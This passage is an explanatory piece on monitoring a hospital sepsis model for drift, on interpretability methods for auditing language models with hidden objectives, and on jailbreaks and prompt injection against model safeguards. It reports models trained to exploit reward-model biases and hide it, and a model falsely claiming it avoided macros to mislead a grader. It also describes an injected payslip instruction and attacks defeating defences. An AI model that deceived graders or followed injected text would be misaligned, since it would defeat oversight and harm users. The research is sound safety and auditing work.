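| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before clinicians began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

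The model's inputs include clinicians' orders, such as antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Early scores also use less data, which would lower any model's AUC, but a result no better than guessing means clinicians learned little from the alerts that they had not already noticed.

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use.

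In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. Version 2 still produced many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

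### Kinds of drift

The 2021 validation used data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the alerts from version 1 in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients after the first case, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

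Drift takes several forms, and each needs a different check:

| Kind of drift | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift: some kinds of case become more or less common | Hospitals cancel planned surgery, so the remaining patients are sicker | Compare recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period |
| Recording change: the same fact enters the system differently | A laboratory changes its units | Look for missing values, impossible values and sudden jumps |
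| Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases look the same | Infections rise in winter | Count confirmed cases |
| Concept drift: the same inputs lead to different outcomes | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same incomes and debts default more often | Compare predictions with later outcomes |

Several kinds of change often occur together. They can also build up slowly, which makes them harder to notice than a sudden change such as a pandemic. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by STAT, a health-news outlet, which found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

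### Measuring a shift

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants have changed. The analyst sorts cases into bands and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one.

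The sepsis alerts give two bands, patients with an alert and patients without. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients had an alert on a given day, or 9.4%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 20.5%. The PSI is

(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205 / 0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795 / 0.906) ≈ 0.10

The share of patients with alerts had more than doubled, and one hospital system had switched the alerts off, but the PSI had only just reached "moderate". Analysts typically sort scores into more bands, about ten, which could only raise the PSI but would also make it noisier. For a hospital with 50 patients a week, a ten-band PSI would average about 0.18 by chance, even if nothing had changed.

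A two-sample test takes the number of cases into account. It asks how likely a difference of this size would be if both groups came from the same population. Combining the two groups gives an alert rate of 13.8%, and the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

√(0.138 × 0.862 × (1/10,159 + 1/6,634)) ≈ 0.0054

The actual difference of 0.112 is about 20 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a measurement with many possible values, such as temperature, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions.

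With thousands of patients, however, a test can detect differences too small to matter. In the eight weeks before the pandemic reached these hospitals, the share of patients with alerts varied between 8.5% and 9.6%. The lowest and highest weeks differ by 2.6 standard errors, which is significant by a standard test, but the population stability index (PSI) between them is only 0.001. A monitor that repeats the test every week on dozens of inputs will regularly produce alarms for differences this small.

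A control chart reduces the problem by setting limits wide enough for ordinary variation. Over those eight weeks, 9.03% of patients had an alert on an average day. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the average:

0.0903 ± 3 × √(0.0903 × 0.9097 / n)

where n is the number of patients. All eight weeks fall within the limits. The chart then continues as follows:

| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Upper limit |
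|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.1% |

The chart signals in the second week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a chart like this might have warned the hospital at least a week earlier. This estimate is rough because the figures combine 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's limits would be wider.

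### False alarms and missed changes

In the second week, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients than in the week before and 10 fewer alerts a day. The share of patients with alerts rose because the hospitals had fewer patients who were unlikely to trigger one. Wong and colleagues attribute the rise to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. They did not measure the model's accuracy, which may not have changed, and alert counts cannot show whether it did.

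The signal is still useful. Nurses had more alerts to deal with by the fourth week, whether or not the alerts were right, and hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19. But an engineer who took the signal as proof that the model was broken might retrain the model on a few abnormal weeks and make it worse. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that many control-chart methods come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform and engineers have much more control over how they collect them.

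Checks on inputs can also miss a serious failure. If interest rates rise while the mix of loan applicants stays the same, the PSI is exactly 0, two-sample tests show no difference and the control chart stays flat, even if twice as many borrowers default. The bank needs data on loan outcomes to detect this kind of concept drift, because no statistic computed from the inputs alone can reveal it.

### Waiting for outcomes

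Outcomes often arrive too late to be much use for monitoring. A borrower can default in the fourth year of a five-year loan, after the bank has approved thousands more loans with the same model. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival for five days. This shortens the wait, but it would not show whether the model had become worse at predicting deaths in the other 25 days.

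Hospitals also need enough cases to detect a decline in performance. Suppose the share of sepsis cases a model catches falls from 60% to 50%. For that drop to equal three standard errors, the hospital needs about 0.6 × 0.4 × (3 / 0.1)² = 216 patients with sepsis. At the rate in the 2021 validation, Michigan would see that many in about four weeks. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 102 cases in five and a half months at two small hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. At that rate, either hospital alone would need nearly two years.

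Even a label that arrives quickly can be disputed. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's model against three accepted definitions of sepsis, using the same 198,494 patient visits. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 visits with sepsis), 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports (2,366), and 0.85 under a definition designed for public-health surveillance (3,881). A hospital that changed its definition between two checks could therefore see a large change in measured accuracy even though the model had not changed.

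### When an alert changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient and the patient stays well, the record contains an alert with no illness after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon a useful model because treating the patients it flags prevents complications, which makes the model look less accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop a complication without treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so it catches 60% of cases and 30% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 60 complications. The hospital then records 70 complications, 30 of them among flagged patients. Based on these records, the model appears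 to catch only 43% of cases, and only 15% of its alerts appear correct. More effective treatment would lower both figures further.

They propose estimating what would have happened without the model. Let D be the complication, A an alert and CE the model's effect on the overall complication rate. The share of alerts that were right is then

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the example, CE is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03, which gives 0.15 + 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.30, the correct figure. The hospital cannot observe the 0.10, because it never sees what would have happened without treatment. But if nobody received the treatment before, 20% of patients receive it now, and the treatment lowers their risk by 15 percentage points on average, then CE is 0.2 × −0.15 = −0.03.

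This method recovered the true figures in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, but it depends on knowing how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so to estimate the treatment's effect the hospital has to account for everything that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome, and it cannot test whether it has missed something. The method also covers only models that make a single prediction per patient, so it cannot be used for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

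The most reliable alternative is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps, but much harder once clinicians rely on it. A hospital can instead track whether patient outcomes improve overall, but they may improve because of the season or a new drug, and may not improve if doctors ignore a good model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes changing the model to predict what will happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Ideally, such a model is trained on data from randomised trials.

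With sepsis, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so a patient may meet the definition partly because an alert prompted those orders. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy. The effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, and all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians. A hospital can do this before it starts using a model, but afterwards it would have to give up the alerts.

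### Medical AI after release

Hospitals have better tools for monitoring a model than they had in 2018, but the record of Epic's sepsis model suggests that many use them late or not at all. The first external validation of version 2 across several health systems appeared in February 2026, more than three years after its release. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were already using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have checked version 1 locally and found that it worked well enough, since its AUC in published studies ranges from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). But Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating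 them on their own patients.

As a local check, Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's AUC for every week of their silent test and found no drift. The result covers less than six months, with the model's settings fixed and no clinician acting on its scores, so the hospitals would need to repeat the check once the alerts were live. They also recalculated the AUC using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far higher than version 1's in a similar analysis at Michigan.

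In May 2026 Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis-detection device, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Clearance allows a company to sell a device on the evidence available at the time. It does not establish which threshold suits a particular hospital's patients, or whether nurses there will still be reading the alerts a year later. An accurate model also does not necessarily save lives. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths, so a hospital that wants to know will have to track patient outcomes as well as alerts.

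## Reading the internals of language models, 2022 to 2026

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis model's alerts with what happened to its patients. The developer of a language model has less evidence to check, because the model can give a fluent answer for a bad reason, and a model that has learned to hide something won't reveal it when asked. Researchers have therefore tried to read language models' activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing an input.

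In the two-neuron version of the loan model, the activations are a = 3 × income + history and b = income + debt, which equal 2.3 and 1.0 for the applicant who scored 0.8. A language model processes text in word pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of thousands of activations for every token.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. Given the activations h, it computes

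probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c))

where w · h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. The developer collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on them, and fits the weights w and the constant c to the activations.

Suppose the bank wants to detect applicants with heavy debts and a poor record, using only a and b. Neither number is enough by itself, because both depend on income. But

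3b − a = 3 × debt − history

and the income cancels out. Our applicant gets 0.7, while someone with a debt of 0.9 and a history of 0.2 gets 2.5, whatever they earn. A probe with the weights −1 and 3 can therefore separate the two, though nobody designed the model to measure this. The loan model itself uses a different combination, a − b. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to reach its answer.

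### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples, so the developer must know what to look for. To find concepts that nobody had listed in advance, researchers first examined neurons one at a time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that most neurons in language models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Researchers call this superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, as "heavy debts and a poor record" does in the loan model.

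From 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation list h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from f:

f = ReLU(W₁h + c₁)

ĥ = W₂f + c₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, c₁ and c₂ to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features above 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which some versions base on the sum of the feature values instead of the number of active features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to understand than the neurons.

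The developer has to choose λ. Suppose 40 features rebuild an activation with an error of 0.10, and 100 features rebuild it with an error of 0.06. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.14 and 0.16, so training favours the 40 features. With λ = 0.0005, the totals are 0.12 and 0.11, so training favours the 100. Neither set is the true list of concepts in the model, if such a list exists.

Researchers usually name a feature by having another AI model read the texts on which it is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also test what a feature does by changing it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a test is better evidence than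 a plausible name because it shows that the feature affects the output.

### A contest over harmful intent

By 2025 many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders, but they had no list of true concepts to check the autoencoders' features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful for a practical task: detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a chat model with nine billion parameters.

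The training set had 4,046 requests. Some were harmful requests in disguise, and some contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. Another 3,850 requests came from other collections and used disguises that were not in the training set. Smith and colleagues expected features to do well on these unfamiliar requests because they thought a classifier that used only a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

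Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, with a perfect AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit it, but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the rebuilt activations ĥ. These scored only 0.002 lower than the original probes on familiar test requests, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that was useful mainly for unfamiliar requests.

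The features also exposed a flaw in the data. One feature separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which also kept the probe from learning them. They point out that other researchers had used simpler methods to find similar faults.

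The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, that the field had probably invested too much in them, and that it should give them lower priority in its own work. The team's own test covered only one task on one model, which is a narrow basis for such a decision, and the probe's nearly perfect score left the features little room to do better. But the team also relied on other groups' negative results on tasks such as making a model forget something. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has since called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

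At the end of November 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead judge its methods by how well they performed on measurable tasks, trying the simplest method first. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for making unexpected discoveries, but it recommends collecting labelled examples instead when researchers already know what they want to study. Anthropic has continued to work on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

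### The auditing game

Probes were well suited to the harmful-intent test because Smith and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had thousands of examples of it. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective doesn't know what the objective is and has no examples of it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game to practise on this harder problem. One team gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

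The objective was to exploit a reward model. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers, and adjust the chatbot to get higher scores. If the reward model has biases, the chatbot can learn to satisfy those instead of the user. The Anthropic team invented a research paper listing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on documents about this paper, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. To win, a team had to find what the model's odd habits had in common.

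Three of the four teams succeeded, by questioning the model, searching its training data and examining features from a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. With only one team in that position, it is unclear which kind of access was decisive.

AI agents can play such a game repeatedly, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent working alone won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were crucial to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on unfamiliar models.

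The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one that had never processed them. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the training data.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One game with one hidden objective provides too little evidence for choosing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests or faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

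An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results, averaged over all 56 models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model prepares many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prepares many chats in which the target writes the user's part | 53.2% |
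| A helper model prepares the openings of many replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat. The agents often did not use these tools, and never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

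White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

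The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. For one model that faked programming solutions, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the agent, as when models whose activations were steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

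Features could still help considerably. In one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about government and AI. With each of two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 runs.

These results look worse for interpretability than those of the earlier game, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders, which had never processed the material that taught the hidden behaviours. The auditing agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A blind game at Anthropic in 2026 was better designed to measure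 this, as it included two ordinary models alongside three saboteurs.

### Turning an activation into text and back

With a sparse autoencoder, somebody still has to work out what each feature means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. It uses two language models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives a single activation list h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

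‖h − R(z)‖²

which has the same form as the first term of the sparse autoencoder's objective. The text, of fewer than 500 tokens, takes the place of the sparse features. If it leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor can't restore it, and the error grows.

A plain copy of the original model would write nonsense if used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first has Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts, emphasising what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write its summary of a text from the activation at the end of that text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

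In the main training, the verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each description. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples to rebuild activations more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from normal language.

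The measure of success is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.50 for the mean and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised these to 0.6 to 0.8. The texts therefore still lose 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the score does not show whether the lost part matters for safety.

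A good score does not guarantee a truthful text either, because the two models could develop a private code in which word order, for example, carries information that no reader would notice. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. To test for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished texts, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

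### Russian answers to English questions

The most convincing case came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to five such conversations, each answered in a different language. In all five, the texts mentioned that language long before the model began its answer, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, they mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

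The model seemed to have learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The texts had led to a prediction about something outside the model, so the researchers could check it without relying on the texts.

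In another case, a user told the model to compute a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this.

The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot. The line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. The steering worked about half the time, with rhymes that ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the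 other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is moderate evidence, because the edit clearly had an effect but may only have made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, and the steered model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it can't have worked by making a particular word more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

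### False details

The verbaliser's texts often contain false statements. Its text for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most of the errors are, like this one, related to the passage's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such statements against the passages and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens.

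In principle the reconstructor could expose false statements, since deleting them should worsen the reconstruction only slightly. Deleting true statements did worsen it more on average, but the differences were too noisy to show whether a particular statement was false. More training improved the reconstructions but left the rate of false statements roughly the same.

A reader can check statements about the passage against the passage itself, but there is no equivalent check for statements about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a large language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The texts may therefore not be faithful explanations, so the team treats them as ideas to confirm by other means.

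The computation they require also limits their use. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reading one activation then takes about 500 tokens of output. Reading the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about five million, so an auditor has to choose which parts of a long conversation to read. A probe needs only one multiplication and addition per activation, which makes it practical to run on live traffic.

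### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that exploited its reward model's biases. Earlier agents had needed the exploiting model's training data, or a sparse autoencoder trained on that data, to find the common cause. This time the team trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented paper.

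Agents using the natural language autoencoder could now find the cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's texts for that answer, and found a reference to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

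When agents could search all the training data, the natural language autoencoder raised their success rate further. It did not help agents that could search only the part containing the invented paper, because they found the paper almost immediately.

The result is an advance on the earlier game, since an outside auditor may never get a developer's training data. But the verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so the auditor would still need its weights. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor with a new model would not know in advance which layer to read, and would have to train autoencoders at several layers or risk choosing the wrong layer.

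### How much interpretability can deliver

Amodei argues that developers need to understand the inside of their models before AI becomes much more powerful, mainly because a model that deceives people will also give misleading answers about itself, which makes questioning it unreliable. He adds that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of problems, including some that nobody had thought to test for. He was willing to bet on reaching this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

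Nanda (2025) replied in May, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that no current line of research, interpretability or otherwise, would make the monitoring of superintelligent systems highly reliable. He agrees that behaviour can mislead, but objects that people apply this strict standard to behavioural tests and forget to apply it to interpretability. He points to errors in the best existing interpretability tools and to the difficulty of proving a negative, since a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

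Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but acknowledged that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. He still wants researchers to work on interpretability as one of several safeguards. He is also unsure of his long-term forecast, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people would not.

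The Russian answers support Amodei, since the readings helped find a fault in a commercial model's training data before the model was released. A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable Anthropic model, also supports him. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model itself never wrote this. A careful reviewer could have caught the false line without looking inside the model, but would have had to guess the reason for it.

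On reliability, the evidence favours Nanda. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds it in 58% of those models, the best rate in AuditBench, and never accuses a harmless one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is still

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, a model that passes the audit still has an 8% chance of having a hidden objective, hardly lower than before the audit. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. An audit that found 99.9% of hidden objectives would reduce the chance in this example to about 0.01%. AuditBench appeared before natural language autoencoders. These might improve its success rates, but nobody has shown that they come close to 99.9%.

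Anthropic's own safety reports use interpretability in the way Nanda recommends. The February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's internals at greater length, including large-scale monitoring of activations during training. Interpretability also helped show that some models recognise tests without saying so. But both reports present behavioural tests as the primary evidence. The April report describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, and warns that the same methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

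A second method helps only if it finds hidden objectives that the first one misses. If two audits each find 58% of hidden objectives and their failures are independent, the chance of a hidden objective after two clean results falls to about 1.9%, but it stays at 4.5% if both miss the same models. In AuditBench, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had the Petri transcripts, compared with 17 when it had chat alone. But it found a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 with chat alone, because agents that had the transcripts relied on them and asked fewer questions of their own. An auditor with both tools would probably do better to run a separate investigation with each and pool the results.

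## Attacks on language-model safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Even a model with no hidden objectives can do harm if an attacker supplies one. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that an outsider inserts into a model's input to make the model follow the outsider's wishes instead of the user's. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually produce content that could endanger the public, while injections harm particular users, such as by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

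### No small ε for text

If no pixel in an image changes by more than a small ε, the image still shows the same thing, so any new answer from a classifier is a mistake. Text has no comparable limit on edits that guarantees the meaning stays the same. Changing one letter in "the bank may now lend to her" can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the meaning, while translating the sentence into French changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning. An attacker can also write an entirely new text of any length.

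Mistakes are also harder to define. A school lesson about a chemical reaction and instructions for producing a banned substance may share much of their vocabulary but differ in what they enable a reader to do. Someone has to judge each answer, and when there are thousands, researchers usually use another AI model. Nasr and colleagues warn that these models can also be fooled, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

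Agents, which act through tools such as a browser or an email account, can also be attacked through the content they read. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers can separate the two, but nothing guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the page. For example, if the bank has an agent summarise applicants' payslips, an applicant could add a sentence to a payslip telling the agent to recommend approval. If the agent complies, the loan officer will see the applicant's words presented as the agent's recommendation.

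*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible carriers of indirect prompt injection. It has affected commercial products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose a user's data without any action by the user.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

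Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some add reminders to the model's instructions, and others train the model on known attacks. A third group filters text with a separate detector, and the rest rely on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

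One training-based defence let through 2% of the attacks in a standard, fixed test but 96% of those adapted to defeat it. The most resistant filter let through 71% of adapted attacks. A defence with a hidden check failed against 76% of a program's attacks when the program had no information about the check, and 95% when it had a full description.

Image defences had failed in the same way between 2018 and 2020, and Carlini and Tramèr took part in both rounds of attacks. Training on a fixed collection of attacks repeats an approach that worked poorly for images in 2014, before researchers began searching for the worst case during training. Nasr and colleagues think evaluation is now worse than it was for images a decade ago, because researchers often reuse old lists of attacks that a new defence may have learned to recognise.

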